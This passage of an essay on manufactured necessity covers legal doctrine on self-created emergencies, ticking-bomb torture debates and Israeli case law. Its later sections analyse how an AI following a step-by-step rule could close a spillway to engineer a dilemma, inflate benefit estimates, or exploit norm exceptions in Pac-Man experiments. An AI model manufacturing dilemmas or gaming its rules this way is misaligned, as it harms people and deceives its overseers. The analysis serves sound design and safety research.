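Robinson thinks courts should let the arsonist keep his defence for burning the farm. Once a town is in danger, everyone has an interest in somebody lighting a firebreak, even if that person caused the danger. Taking away the arsonist's defence might discourage him from lighting it. It would also entitle a farmer who cared more about his crops than the townspeople to stop him by force. And if the arsonist and a firefighter burned the same field side by side to save the town, only the firefighter would be acting lawfully.

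Robinson would instead convict the arsonist of intentionally causing the farm to burn, because he lit the forest fire with that aim. Like the traditional approach, this relies on what the arsonist did and intended at the start, but it leaves the later act justified. He would be just as guilty if firefighters burned the farm before he could get to it, as he had hoped someone would. Removing his defence wouldn't help the prosecution in that case, because he didn't burn the farm himself. If he had only been aware of a risk that somebody would have to burn the farm, he would be guilty of recklessly causing it to burn. He would still have a good reason to save the town, because he could be liable for its destruction if he didn't.

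The arsonist could also defend the earlier act. If a gang had forced him to light the forest fire, for example, he could plead duress.

Robinson finds some precedent for separating the two acts. In *David v. Larochelle*, a Massachusetts civil case from 1936, a sheriff forgot to fill in the name and time on a man's summons. When the man failed to appear in court, the sheriff arrested him. The court held that the arrest was justified, but made the sheriff pay for the harm his carelessness had caused. In *Fain v. Commonwealth*, a Kentucky case from 1879, a man said that a disorder made him violent when woken. He had gone to sleep armed in the public room of a hotel, and he killed someone. The court thought he deserved some punishment for going to sleep there armed, but knew of no law that allowed it. Under Robinson's proposal, that act could have made him guilty of reckless homicide.

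Robinson argues that the arsonist should be guilty of more than attempted destruction, even though burning the farm prevented more harm than it caused once the forest was on fire. Otherwise, he says, criminals could reduce their liability simply by arranging an emergency first. He also thinks the balance of good and harm depends on where one starts, since neither the farm nor the town was in danger before the forest fire.

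The proposal is most controversial when the earlier act was lawful. Robinson imagines a member of the Palestine Liberation Organization who walks into a public meeting of the Jewish Defense League, hoping that the people there will attack him so that he can injure them in self-defence. Although the man had every right to walk in, Robinson would convict him, because the law often makes a harmless act criminal when someone does it with a criminal aim. Possessing tools, for example, can amount to attempted burglary if their owner intends to burgle a house with them. Robinson admits that the man's intention would be hard to prove. An AI's reason for closing a spillway would be similarly hard to prove if the closure looked like routine maintenance.

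DeGirolami accepts the point about the tools but thinks Robinson is inconsistent. Robinson holds that an act with a net benefit is justified whatever the actor was thinking, but would punish the schemer because of what he was thinking. DeGirolami asks why a plan that matters enough to convict the schemer shouldn't also affect whether the later act was justified. Robinson can fairly answer that these are different questions. The people in the town need to know whether anyone may burn the farm, which doesn't depend on the arsonist's plan. The plan is relevant to whether he had any right to put them in that situation.

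### Judging the whole plan

Finkelstein and Katz argue that courts should instead let the plan determine the status of the acts within it. Under their whole-plan rule, a court would judge a sequence of acts against the other sequences available at the start, whereas under a step-by-step rule it would judge each act only against the other acts available at that moment.

They think the tracing and accomplice approaches fail because both judge conduct one step at a time. Consider a man who provokes an attack so that he can kill the attacker in self-defence. By provoking the attack, he causes himself to kill later. If killing in self-defence is permissible, he has only brought about a permissible act, and it is hard to see what is wrong with that. They argue that applying either approach consistently would therefore mean acquitting the people its supporters want to convict.

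This argument is weaker against the arsonist, because lighting a forest fire near a town is wrong whatever he plans to do next. It is much stronger when the earlier act would otherwise be harmless, such as when an AI closes a spillway in dry weather.

To support the whole-plan rule, Finkelstein and Katz compare contrived defences with deterrent threats. Most people think a homeowner may not shoot a thief merely to protect a television. But may he threaten to? Their argument that he may go further has three steps:

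1. He may sincerely threaten to shoot, because a threat is not a shooting and will probably prevent the theft without any violence.
2. If so, he may install a spring gun, a device that fires automatically at intruders, to make the threat credible, as long as he warns people about it.
3. If he may let a machine carry out the threat, he may carry it out himself.

Finkelstein and Katz conclude that the owner may shoot the thief after all. For the second step, they borrow an argument from Alexander. An owner may keep his valuables on a dangerous mountaintop, and needn't move them when a determined thief announces that he will get them or die trying. It is not obvious why a well-advertised spring gun is any worse. The third step faces the objection that once the threat has failed, shooting the thief no longer deters him. They answer that a person can firmly resolve to carry out a plan and refuse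 to reconsider, which makes him rather like a spring gun.

If the plan decides whether an act is permissible, the homeowner in the threat case may shoot, because his plan is permissible overall even though shooting is normally wrong. On the same test, the contriver loses his defence, because his act is normally permissible but belongs to a plan that is not. Finkelstein and Katz prefer this combination of results, and think that of the approaches to contrived defences, only Hruschka's secondary duty fits it. They also require proportion. Nobody may threaten a nuclear strike to keep people off a lawn, and a man who starves himself until he needs to steal a loaf of bread might not have done anything serious enough to lose his defence.

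The whole-plan rule also handles the case of the man and his painting, since his plan to buy and destroy it wasn't wrong. But many people would reject the rule because it permits shooting a fleeing burglar over a television. They could accept that a plan can make a permissible act wrong but deny that it can make a wrongful act permissible, since a homeowner's sensible plan for preventing thefts doesn't obviously give him a right to kill the thief.

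Christopher (2011), in *Permissible Parts in Impermissible Wholes & Impermissible Parts in Permissible Wholes*, objects that a single case can be of both kinds. Suppose A tells B, "I will kill you if you steal my property." A knows the threat will probably deter B, but hopes it will provoke B into trying to kill A. B steals the property and attacks, and A kills him. The killing seems to belong to a permissible plan if the case is treated as a deterrent threat that failed, but it belongs to an impermissible plan if the case is treated as contrived self-defence. Christopher concludes that Finkelstein and Katz's approach gives no definite answer.

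They could reply that A's only plan was to get B killed, and that the deterrent effect, which he foresaw but didn't want, was never part of it. This would settle Christopher's case, but not one in which A wanted both results. A whole-plan rule requires a way to decide what the plan was, and people often act for several reasons at once.

The rule is also bad advice during an emergency. If the arsonist's plan made it impermissible for him to burn the farm, he would have to let the town burn. Judging the whole plan makes much better sense when a court is deciding afterwards how far to hold him responsible.

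### Alexander and DeGirolami on justification

Alexander thinks all this theory is unnecessary. He judges a person's culpability separately at each moment, by the risks the person believed he was creating for others and his reasons for creating them. Alice was culpable when she blew up the dam to flood Ben's farm. Once she had done that, diverting the river was right, and arguably her duty, but she should not go free merely for that. He adds that the Model Penal Code, as he interprets it, comes close to the correct result.

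Alexander supports his view of the later act by considering what a well-informed bystander may do. In the film *Death Wish* (1974), a vigilante makes himself look vulnerable so that muggers will attack him and he can kill them. Alexander thinks that if the vigilante's gun jams, a bystander who knows the whole plan may shoot the muggers to save him, because their murderous attack is worse than anything he did to invite it. Alexander reasons that if a bystander may defend the vigilante, the vigilante may defend himself.

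Alexander's method deals with the painting easily, since the buyer never put anyone else at risk. Under his method, a lawful earlier act can also be culpable. An AI that closes a spillway because it wants a farm to flood creates a risk to the farmer for a bad reason, even if the maintenance rules allow the closure. Alexander's view that results don't affect culpability is disputed. On his view, Alice was as culpable when the dam broke as she would have been if the farm had never flooded, whereas criminal law often punishes completed crimes more heavily than failed ones.

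DeGirolami believes this division misses part of what it means to call an act justified. In his main example, adapted from a case he had argued for the prosecution in Massachusetts, Joe has been drinking and stabs his girlfriend Jane in the head with a broken bottle. He can't find a phone, so he drives her to hospital to save her life. Charged with drunk driving, he pleads necessity. Driving was better than letting Jane die, but DeGirolami thinks that calling it justified also expresses approval, which Joe hasn't earned in the way an innocent driver would. DeGirolami thinks most people would want to know who stabbed Jane before deciding whether the drive was justified.

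The idea that fault should rule out the defence dates back to at least 1596, when Francis Bacon wrote that necessity is no defence for someone whose own wrong caused it. Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui, an eighteenth-century legal philosopher, disagreed, at least about people in desperate need. He asked whether we must let a man starve because he has wasted all his money.

DeGirolami takes a position between these two. He would presume that defendants have no necessity defence if they purposely, knowingly or recklessly committed a crime that directly caused the emergency, whether or not they foresaw it. If Joe meant to stab Jane, for example, he would count as having purposely created the need to drive drunk. A defendant could rebut the presumption with evidence that he lacked that kind of fault, that his crime didn't directly cause the emergency, or that the harm he avoided clearly and substantially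 outweighed the harm he did. The prosecution would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was not justified.

Joe could probably use the last way of rebutting the presumption, since a life is worth far more than the risk of a short drunken drive, but the arsonist could use it too. A town clearly outweighs a farm, and the more people he had endangered, the easier this would be to show. He wouldn't automatically win, but a rule about culpable creation shouldn't reward someone for creating a bigger emergency. The presumption also applies only when the earlier act was a crime, so it seems not to cover people who engineer their emergencies lawfully.

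Alexander's and Robinson's approach gives a better result in Joe's case. It makes him guilty of a serious assault but treats the drive to hospital as the one decent thing he did that night. DeGirolami is right that nobody should praise Joe, but a court can find that an act was right without praising the person who did it. Under the same approach, the arsonist is still guilty, because he already intended the farm to burn when he lit the forest fire.

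### Necessity pleas by states

States, too, sometimes break their treaties and plead necessity. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rule in Article 25 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state may plead necessity only if breaking its obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and didn't seriously impair an essential interest of the states owed that obligation or of the international community. Article 25(2)(b) rules out the plea if the state "has contributed to the situation of necessity".

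This rule is closer to Colorado's than to the Model Penal Code's, because it mentions neither intention nor negligence. The Commission's commentary softens it by requiring the contribution to be substantial and not merely incidental. A strict rule may also do less damage here than in criminal law, because a state whose plea fails can usually still protect its people in an emergency and make reparation for the breach afterwards.

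In 1997 the International Court of Justice applied an earlier draft of the rule to a dispute over dams on the Danube. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of dams and locks at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. In 1989 Hungary suspended and then abandoned its work at Nagymaros, arguing that the project threatened the environment and Budapest's water supply. The Court accepted that these were essential interests, but found that the dangers were not certain or imminent enough and that Hungary could have dealt with them in other ways.

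The Court added that Hungary could not have relied on necessity in any case, because it had helped bring about the situation. Hungary had signed the treaty knowing what the project involved. It had then asked to slow the work down in 1983 and to speed it up in early 1989, months before suspending it. The Court treated Hungary's contribution as enough to rule out the defense, without suggesting that Hungary had done any of this in order to escape the treaty later.

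Tribunals found the same words much harder to apply to Argentina's economic collapse. In the 1990s Argentina attracted foreign investors to its gas industry by promising to calculate tariffs in dollars. During the crisis of 2001 and 2002 it abandoned the peso's fixed exchange rate with the dollar and converted the tariffs into pesos, which then lost most of their value. Investors brought claims under a treaty between Argentina and the United States, and Argentina pleaded necessity.

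In *CMS v. Argentina* (2005), the tribunal rejected Argentina's plea of necessity, partly because the country's own policies over several years had contributed substantially to the crisis. It awarded the company about $133 million. In *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006), which arose from the same crisis and the same tariff measures, another tribunal found that the investors had not proved any such contribution, and it excused Argentina for the period from December 2001 to April 2003. Francisco Rezek sat on both three-member tribunals.

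The two tribunals disagreed partly about the burden of proof. The *CMS* tribunal was satisfied that Argentina had contributed, while the *LG&E* tribunal expected the investors to prove it. It is also unclear what counts as a contribution when a policy followed in good faith turns out badly. The tribunal in *Continental Casualty v. Argentina* (2008), which largely accepted Argentina's defence, gave weight to international institutions' praise for the country's economic policies before the crash.

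The problem is clearest in a third gas case, *Enron v. Argentina*. The tribunal rejected the necessity plea in 2007, relying on an economist's opinion that Argentina's policies had helped cause the crisis. A review committee annulled the award in 2010, partly because the tribunal had adopted the economist's conclusion without first deciding what "contributed" means in law.

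## Ticking-bomb cases and how they are constructed

States also plead necessity for what their officials do to prisoners. The most familiar example is torture, and the most familiar argument for it is the ticking-bomb case. In 1978 the philosopher Henry Shue imagined a fanatic who has hidden a nuclear device in the centre of Paris and would rather die than help anyone find it. There isn't time to evacuate the city. The only hope of preventing the explosion is to torture him until he reveals where the device is.

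If officials have no other way to stop the bomb, torture looks like the lesser evil. Shue conceded that he couldn't see how to deny this in a case exactly like his, but warned that "artificial cases make bad ethics". Philosophers have argued ever since about whether officials really face such a choice, and it also matters how they came to face it.

### What the case assumes

A ticking-bomb case has to rule out every way of dealing with the bomb except torture. The Association for the Prevention of Torture's *Defusing the Ticking Bomb Scenario* (2007), which argues for an absolute ban, lists ten assumptions behind the case.

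| Assumption | Exit it closes | Can officials make it true? |
|---|---|---|
| The bomb is real | Doing nothing, because there may be no attack | No |
| The captive is the right person | Letting him go and looking for somebody else | No |
| He knows where the bomb is | Finding someone who does | No |
| Torture will make him tell the truth in time | Refusing because torture would achieve nothing | Partly, by training torturers |
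| Nothing else will work | Humane questioning, searches, wiretaps, evacuation | Yes, by neglecting them |
| Time is short | Waiting for one of those to succeed | Yes, by delaying |
| It happens only once | Refusing because of what a regular practice would lead to | No, and preparing for the next case makes it less true |

The deadline has to fall within a narrow range. As the Association for the Prevention of Torture points out, if the attack is some way off, the police can evacuate the area, and humane questioning has more time to work. If the attack is very close, the captive can stop the torture by sending the police to the wrong place, and the bomb will explode before they discover the lie.

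The case also relies on several certainties at once. Fritz Allhoff, a philosopher who defends the use of such cases, lists four in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Why Talk about Ticking Time-Bombs* (2009): the captive is a terrorist, he has the information, torture will produce it, and the police will then disarm the bomb in time. If each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that torture prevents the explosion is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If each is 50% likely, the chance is about 6%, and in both cases the captive is certain to suffer.

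The assumptions in a ticking-bomb case probably strongly affect how people answer. Luban (2005), in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, quotes the lawyer Alan Dershowitz as saying that he asked many audiences after the attacks of 11 September 2001 whether they would support non-lethal torture in such a case, and virtually every hand went up. In a survey that the *Christian Science Monitor* reported that November, only 32% of Americans favoured torturing terror suspects. The comparison is rough because Dershowitz's audiences weren't a random sample and people may be reluctant to keep their hands down when everyone else has raised theirs. To measure the effect of a single assumption, a researcher would have to give randomly chosen groups stories that differed only in that assumption.

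### The critics' argument

Shue, Luban and other critics emphasise different things, but their main argument goes roughly like this:

1. The ticking-bomb case shows at most that torture is permissible when officials know that all its assumptions are true.
2. Officials almost never know this, so in practice a permission to torture would cover torture on suspicion.
3. Torture that works within hours requires people trained beforehand, and an institution to train them.
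4. Such an institution is unlikely to confine itself to rare emergencies.
5. A society therefore has to decide whether to maintain a practice of torture, and one imaginary bomb can't justify that.

Luban supports the second premise with a real case. In 1995, police in the Philippines tortured a Pakistani bomb-maker for weeks, hurting him so badly that they were surprised he survived. On Luban's account, he gave them information that stopped an al-Qaeda plot to blow up eleven American airliners and assassinate the Pope. When they began, the police had heard of possible threats to the Pope but knew of no specific al-Qaeda plot. Luban argues that the lives saved can't justify their decision, because the police would have had the same reasons to torture him, perhaps to death, if there had been no plot.

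Luban then weakens the assumptions to see how far a supporter of torture would go. Suppose one of fifty prisoners may know where a terrorist leader is hiding, but nobody knows which. Should officials torture all fifty? If a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives counts as saving ten, may they torture nine people for it? And if they are willing to torture dozens of people who know nothing, why not a suspect's child? A supporter could insist on near-certainty, but that would exclude most real interrogations. Luban says interrogators of al-Qaeda suspects were nearly always looking for general intelligence rather than a bomb.

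Shue returned to the subject in *Torture in Dreamland* (2006), where he argues that the case misleads people in two ways. It adds advantages that real interrogators lack, such as certainty that they have the right man. It also leaves out the unpleasant things that real torture depends on, including an organisation whose members know how to do it.

This is the basis of the third premise. The Association for the Prevention of Torture considers it ridiculous to think an ordinary person could get information out of a terrorist trained to resist. A state that planned to rely on torture in an emergency would need experienced torturers ready at short notice, with up-to-date techniques and equipment. Luban asks who would teach them, and whether some doctors would have to specialise in keeping prisoners alive until they talked.

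Luban uses historical evidence to assess the fourth premise. During Argentina's "Dirty War", militant cells fled when one of their members had been missing for 48 hours, so the authorities had a real deadline. Many torturers had qualms at first, but by the end young officers were betting on who could kidnap the prettiest girl to rape and torture. Luban also doubts that supervision would prevent this. The official who decides whether a case is an emergency is rarely in the interrogation room, and senior people in large organisations tend to avoid learning details that might incriminate them. At Abu Ghraib, an American prison in Iraq, intelligence officers gave guards vague orders to make sure a prisoner had a bad night.

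The fourth premise is the hardest to prove. Critics naturally choose examples in which things went badly, and a country with independent courts might control its interrogators better than Argentina's military rulers did. The association's claim that any authorisation leads "inevitably" to wider use is stronger than a few historical cases can support. But a serious risk of wider use is enough for the argument, and supporters of torture cannot consistently dismiss risks, since their case for torturing a suspect also depends on one.

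Bufacchi and Arrigo (2006), in *Torture, Terrorism and the State*, argue that the ticking-bomb argument fails even for people who judge acts only by their consequences. The comparison has to include the effects of a state torture programme over many years, as well as one prisoner's pain and the lives of one bomb's victims.

### Closing exits on paper and in fact

A theorist can stipulate that nothing else will work without depriving any real person of a benign option, but an official who writes this in a report is making a factual claim and may have helped to make it true.

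Suppose the police arrest a bomb-maker on Monday and believe that his bomb will explode on Friday. They could search his phone, question his neighbours, or bring in an interrogator who is good at winning prisoners' trust. One officer never asks for the phone, and another leaves the man in a cell until Friday morning. Years earlier, the head of their agency had spent the training budget on teaching coercion and let the best interviewers leave. By Friday, all three may be able to say truthfully that torture is the only thing left to try.

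The second officer manufactured the dilemma if he let the days pass to get an excuse for torture, but not if he was just disorganised. The head of the agency probably never thought about this prisoner. But the institution may do the most damage, because an agency that can only use coercion will lack the same alternatives in every emergency. The Association for the Prevention of Torture similarly argues that a state can't use the money it spends on preparing to torture for other ways of preventing attacks.

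Even the scheming officer can't bring about everything the theorist stipulates. He can delay until little time is left, but he can't make an innocent prisoner guilty or give him knowledge of the bomb. The delay also makes torture less likely to work, since the police have less time to check what the prisoner says. The officer's lesser-evil justification is therefore weaker than the theorist's, even before anyone counts his fault against him. But his fault, like that of the villain at the trolley switch, doesn't weaken the claims of the people in danger.

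### Allhoff's defence of idealised cases

Allhoff (2005), in *A Defense of Torture*, uses the case to test moral principles, so he thinks critics who call it unrealistic have misunderstood its purpose. If a principle forbids torture in every possible situation, one possible situation in which torture is permissible refutes it, however unlikely. Philosophers often argue this way. Foot's case of the organ-harvesting surgeon, for example, can be used against consequentialism even if no such surgeon has ever existed.

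The logic is simple. Write A₁, A₂ and so on for the assumptions, and T for "torture is permissible". The case is supposed to establish this:

If A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ, then T.

These conditions are sufficient for T, but Allhoff doesn't say that they are necessary, so if A₁ is false, T may still be true or false. Showing that real emergencies are messier therefore doesn't refute the claim, but nobody can use it to defend a real interrogation unless every assumption was true at the time. Allhoff accepts that the case doesn't settle less idealised ones, and that it doesn't by itself license the methods American interrogators were using at Guantánamo Bay.

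Allhoff deals with side effects in the same way. If someone objects that torture brutalises the torturer or provokes more terrorism, he replies that "we can merely stipulate our way around them", by adjusting the story until the good effects outweigh the bad. That is a fair way to find out what utilitarianism implies, but an official in a real emergency can adjust the effects only by changing what happens.

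A Kantian could insist that torture is wrong even in the idealised case. Allhoff answers that a moral theory is implausible if it can't accommodate most people's intuition about the bomb. This is unlikely to persuade the Kantian, who already thinks the intuition is mistaken.

Luban says that ticking-bomb stories rest on assumptions amounting to "intellectual fraud". That seems unfair to someone who uses the case only to test a principle. But Allhoff also writes that his argument "paves the way" for justifying torture in the real world, because it removes theories that would rule torture out. That is true, but defeating an absolute ban removes only one objection to torturing a particular prisoner. In the Oxford Uehiro Centre piece, Allhoff says the idealised case can be made relevant either by finding a real case that meets all its assumptions or by arguing from it to less perfect cases. Either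 approach requires evidence that the officials had no alternative.

### Israel's attempt to build a policy on necessity

In 1987 a commission under Moshe Landau, a retired president of Israel's Supreme Court, reported on how the country's internal security service, the General Security Service (now the Israel Security Agency), questioned suspected terrorists. The commission approved "a moderate degree of physical pressure". It also concluded that an interrogator who had to choose between harming a suspect and letting people die could rely on the necessity defence, Israel's version of choice of evils. A committee of ministers then approved a procedure that allowed interrogators to use physical methods when they believed the particular case justified it.

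One of these methods was to shake a suspect's upper body so hard that his head swung back and forth. At least one man died after interrogators shook him. Another was to tie a suspect to a low, tilted chair for long periods, with a sack over his head and loud music playing. Seven petitions against such methods led to the Supreme Court of Israel's *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999). When the judges asked about ticking bombs, some petitioners said force was wrong even then. Others said interrogators were using force when no bomb was ticking, and that this was reason enough to ban it altogether.

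The state argued that an act done from necessity is no crime, and that society should encourage it as the lesser evil. On this view, senior officials could tell interrogators in advance when to commit such acts.

The Court was willing to assume that an interrogator prosecuted for using force to find a bomb might have a defence of necessity. It accepted that the defence could apply even if the bomb was not due to explode for days or weeks, provided that the danger was certain and there was no other way to prevent it. But it held that a possible defence after the event does not give anyone authority to use force in advance. The judges said that necessity concerns "an improvised reaction to an unpredictable event". The legislature would have to pass a law to give interrogators a standing power to use physical force. Until then, neither the government nor the heads of the service could issue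 directives allowing it.

Luban attributes the ruling to interrogators who were "running amok" and torturing two-thirds of their Palestinian captives, but the Court based its decision on the lack of legal authority. The Court did not find that the service had caused its own emergencies, but its reasoning is still useful for thinking about people who do. If an agency can foresee an emergency well enough to write rules for using force in it, it can also prepare an alternative to force.

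The judgment still allowed the Attorney General to issue guidelines on when he would not prosecute interrogators who pleaded necessity, and he did so within two months. The service then wrote internal rules on consulting senior officers before using what it calls "special means". The Israel Democracy Institute says special interrogation methods include painful stress positions, tight shackling and sleep deprivation.

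Later rulings broadened the necessity defence. In *Abu Ghosh* (2017), the Court accepted the defence even though the interrogators may have consulted their superiors first. According to Lawfare's *Back to the 'Ticking Bomb' Doctrine*, the Court also held that the danger need not be immediate if the response is proportionate.

The Supreme Court of Israel's *Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018) went further. Interrogators suspected that Firas Tbeish, a member of Hamas, knew where the group had hidden more than ten weapons. They thought Hamas planned to use them in an attack, but they didn't know when. The Court found that Tbeish had not proved his claim of torture, and that necessity covered the special means the interrogators admitted using. It also upheld the service's internal rules, reasoning that they set out how to consult senior officers and didn't authorise anyone to use force.

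Chachko (2018), in *Tabish v. Attorney General and the Legal Framework Governing Physical Coercion*, argues that these rulings amount to authorisation in practice. Isaac Amit, one of the judges, acknowledged that the Tbeish case was not a classic ticking bomb. But Chachko also thinks forbidding consultation would make little sense, because interrogators who had to decide alone would probably commit more abuses. Amit noted that interrogators had used physical methods much less since the 1999 judgment, so that judgment may have done some good.

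### Who fixed the menu, and when

Shue's fanatic is in custody when it is already too late to try anything else, but Israel had held Tbeish for more than ten months before its security service used special means on him. Israel detained him on 2 November 2011. The security service questioned him on 5 September 2012, and again on 12 September after receiving new intelligence about the weapons. It used special means on 18 September, six days after it first questioned him about that intelligence, and again on 21 September.

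Given these dates, an investigator should ask what the interrogators could have tried on 12 September that they could no longer try on 18 September, and who decided against it. The dates don't prove that the service wasted time, because it may have had no reason to ask about the weapons before September and may have spent those six days trying everything else. After reviewing classified material, the Supreme Court concluded that the interrogators had no other way to get the information. The state described the special means to the judges in a hearing without Tbeish's lawyers. The public therefore can't check whether the alternatives had run out, or why.

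The same questions apply to anyone who says they had no alternative. A list of the options left at the moment of action doesn't show how the others were lost. It helps to have a dated record of what the agent could have done earlier, when each option closed, who closed it, and what they expected to happen next. If an AI reports that it had to flood a farm because the spillway was closed, its operators should look up the closure. If engineers scheduled it in the spring, the AI probably had no part in creating the emergency, but if the AI closed the spillway an hour after the storm warning, the operators need to find out why.

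## Why step-by-step rules give an AI reason to create dilemmas

When an AI closes a spillway just before a storm, the fault may lie in the decision rule its designers gave it. Suppose they wanted it to put people's lives before its own gain, so they gave it a step-by-step rule with two parts:

1. From the acts on the present menu, keep only those that lead to the fewest deaths that day.
2. From the acts that remain, choose the one that brings the largest gain over time.

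This rule works well on day 2. If the spillway is in service, only opening it passes the first part of the rule, and the AI gains nothing. If the spillway is closed, only diverting the water passes, because it causes one death instead of five, and the AI gains 10 units.

The trouble comes on day 1. Keeping the spillway in service and closing it both pass the first part, since neither kills anybody that day. The second part then compares what the AI can gain later. If V is the largest gain available to an AI that goes on following the rule, then:

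V(spillway in service) = 0
V(spillway closed) = 10

So the AI closes the spillway, floods the farm the next day, and kills one person without breaking its rule. A gain of 0.01 units would have the same effect, because the AI settles every tie by choosing the option with the larger gain.

| Plan | Deaths | Gain | Fewest deaths at each step? | Fewest deaths overall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the spillway, then open it | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
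| Keep the spillway, then do nothing | 5 | 0 | No | No |
| Keep the spillway, then divert | 1 | 10 | No | No |
| Close the spillway, then do nothing | 5 | 0 | No | No |
| Close the spillway, then divert | 1 | 10 | Yes | No |

Both plans that end in diverting have the same results, but the step-by-step rule allows only the one that begins with closing the spillway.

This happens because an AI following the rule considers later gains but not later deaths. It would have no reason to close the spillway on day 1 if it ignored both, and considering both would give it a reason not to close the spillway.

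A heavier penalty doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the designers replace the two-part rule with a penalty of λ units for each death above the fewest possible under the options the AI has at that moment. Once the spillway is closed, the fewest possible is one, so the penalty for diverting is λ × (1 − 1) = 0, and closing is still worth 10 units however large λ is. If the penalty applies to every death instead, closing and then diverting is worth 10 − λ, so any λ above 10 deters it.

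### Judging the whole plan in advance

On day 1, a whole-plan rule forbids closing the spillway, because closing it leads to 1 death and leaving it open leads to 0. But the rule also has to specify what the AI should do if the spillway ends up closed anyway.

The designers could forbid diverting after a closure. The AI would then gain nothing from the farm, but five people would die instead of one whenever it had closed the spillway. The ban also might not prevent closures. If closing the spillway saved 1 unit in running costs, an AI following both the two-part rule and this ban would close it to save that unit, then let the town flood.

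It is better to let the AI replan from its current situation, as long as it always counts all the deaths still to come. On day 1 it would keep the spillway open, because closing it leads to a death. On day 2, with the spillway already closed, it would divert. This avoids the main practical objection to Finkelstein and Katz's whole-plan rule, that it seems to require a guilty person to let the town burn. The AI must look at least as far ahead for deaths as for gains. If it counts deaths for a week and gains for a month, closing the spillway two weeks before a storm looks harmless again.

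Now suppose the storm is only 30% likely, and closing the spillway allows maintenance that would avert 0.4 expected deaths, perhaps by preventing the gate from failing next year. Closing causes 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 expected deaths, because the AI will divert the water if the storm comes. The net effect is 0.1 fewer expected deaths, so a whole-plan rule allows closing, whatever the AI's motive. Even if the AI cares only about its expected gain of 0.3 × 10 = 3 units, closing is still the best plan for everyone else.

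However, the AI must compare all the plans open to it. If the maintenance could wait until after the storm, waiting would avert the same 0.4 deaths without causing the 0.3, so the rule would forbid closing now. An AI following the step-by-step rule would instead do its maintenance when the forecast was worst, because closing is worth 3 units to it before a storm that is 30% likely and 9 before one that is 90% likely.

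The whole-plan rule also depends on honest estimates. If the maintenance would really prevent only 0.2 deaths, closing causes more deaths than it prevents. An AI that wants the farm to flood has a reason to overstate the benefit, so someone else should check the estimate.

### Lesser evils in Pac-Man

Researchers have built similar rules into agents that use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error which acts bring the most reward. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues test one in the arcade game Pac-Man. The character Pac-Man collects food in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After he eats a special pellet, the ghosts become scared for a while, and he can eat them for 200 points each. In the "vegan" version of the game, a norm forbids him to eat ghosts.

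The normative supervisor is a separate program that checks the agent's options before every move. It translates the norms and the positions in the maze into logic, and a theorem prover works out which moves the norms forbid. The supervisor removes those moves, and the agent chooses the most rewarding of the rest. If every move breaks a norm, a "lesser evil" module gives each one a score:

score = norms complied with − norms violated

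The agent may then make the move with the highest score, and if several moves tie, it chooses between them by reward.

This rule closely resembles the one that led the AI to close the spillway. If Pac-Man is stuck between two scared ghosts, he may eat whichever one his training favours. An agent that looked far enough ahead could therefore collect points by getting stuck on purpose. Neufeld and colleagues attached their supervisor to an agent that had already learned to play, so it had no chance to learn that being trapped would allow it to eat a ghost. An agent trained with the supervisor in place might learn this.

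An agent trained to hunt ghosts ate about 1.7 per game without the supervisor and none in 100 vegan games with it. In a "vegetarian" version, which protects only the blue ghost, the supervised agent ate 0.01 blue ghosts per game. From the supervisor's records, the researchers identified four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply, and they added a norm against entering them when a ghost was near. The agent then ate no blue ghosts in 100 games, but its win rate fell from 94% to 87%.

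The added norm works like Marcus's duty to avoid conflicts between obligations, because it applies to the earlier choice. The researchers could write it because the maze is small and they could look up where things had gone wrong. The designers of a flood-control system would have to identify the dangerous closures before anyone drowned.

Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, replaced the supervisor's logic with a system in which each norm has a priority, and the program looks for the option that breaks the least important norms. They tested it over 1,000 games.

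| Version of the game | Supervisor | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Neufeld and colleagues | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Vegan | Hatschka and colleagues | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| Vegetarian | Neufeld and colleagues | 0.010 | 0.790 |
| Vegetarian | Hatschka and colleagues | 0.001 | 0.788 |
| Weak vegan | Hatschka and colleagues | 0.002 | 0.043 |

Some of the remaining violations are unavoidable. Pac-Man may be cornered between two scared ghosts, or may reach a special pellet at the same moment as a ghost and eat both.

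The "weak vegan" version is the most relevant to manufactured dilemmas. Pac-Man must never eat the blue ghost, and must not eat the orange one unless he has already eaten a ghost. The first ghost he eats is therefore a violation, but it permits him to eat orange ghosts for the rest of the game. He ate more than twice as many orange ghosts as in the vegan game, but far fewer than in the vegetarian game, where he could eat them freely. This suggests he was not deliberately triggering the exception. As in the earlier experiments, the supervisor advised an agent that had already been trained.

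### Training an agent with penalties

An agent can also learn from its violations. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses the theorem prover during training to penalise every move that breaks a norm. The agent learns to prioritise avoiding violations over scoring points. In a small maze with one ghost, an ordinary agent ate 0.851 ghosts per game, and one trained with penalties ate 0.142. Adding the supervisor during play reduced this to 0.001.

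The agent now considers future violations as well as future points. Neufeld illustrates this with a car that may not cross private land. A supervised car might drive up to the boundary and have to turn back, while a car trained with penalties can choose a lawful route from the start.

But looking ahead for violations doesn't help if the agent can arrange for its later act not to count as one. Neufeld acknowledges this problem. When two norms conflict and one has priority, her system treats obeying the more important one as full compliance. That seems right for a parent who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital, but wrong if the agent's own actions created the conflict. Neufeld suggests that the agent should then perhaps be penalized whatever it does. She leaves telling the two situations apart for later work.

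The system also has trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations, such as when an agent ought to do a, and ought to do b if it doesn't do a. Because the agent can do only one thing at a time, the obligation to do a forbids b and every other act. The agent therefore receives the same penalty for b as for something worse. An AI that had failed to open a working spillway would receive the same penalty for letting five people drown as for diverting the water and killing one.

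Neufeld proves that in her system the size of the penalty for violations doesn't affect which behaviour counts as most compliant. Designers therefore don't have to find the right number, but a larger penalty also won't stop an agent from exploiting an exception.

### Norm avoidance

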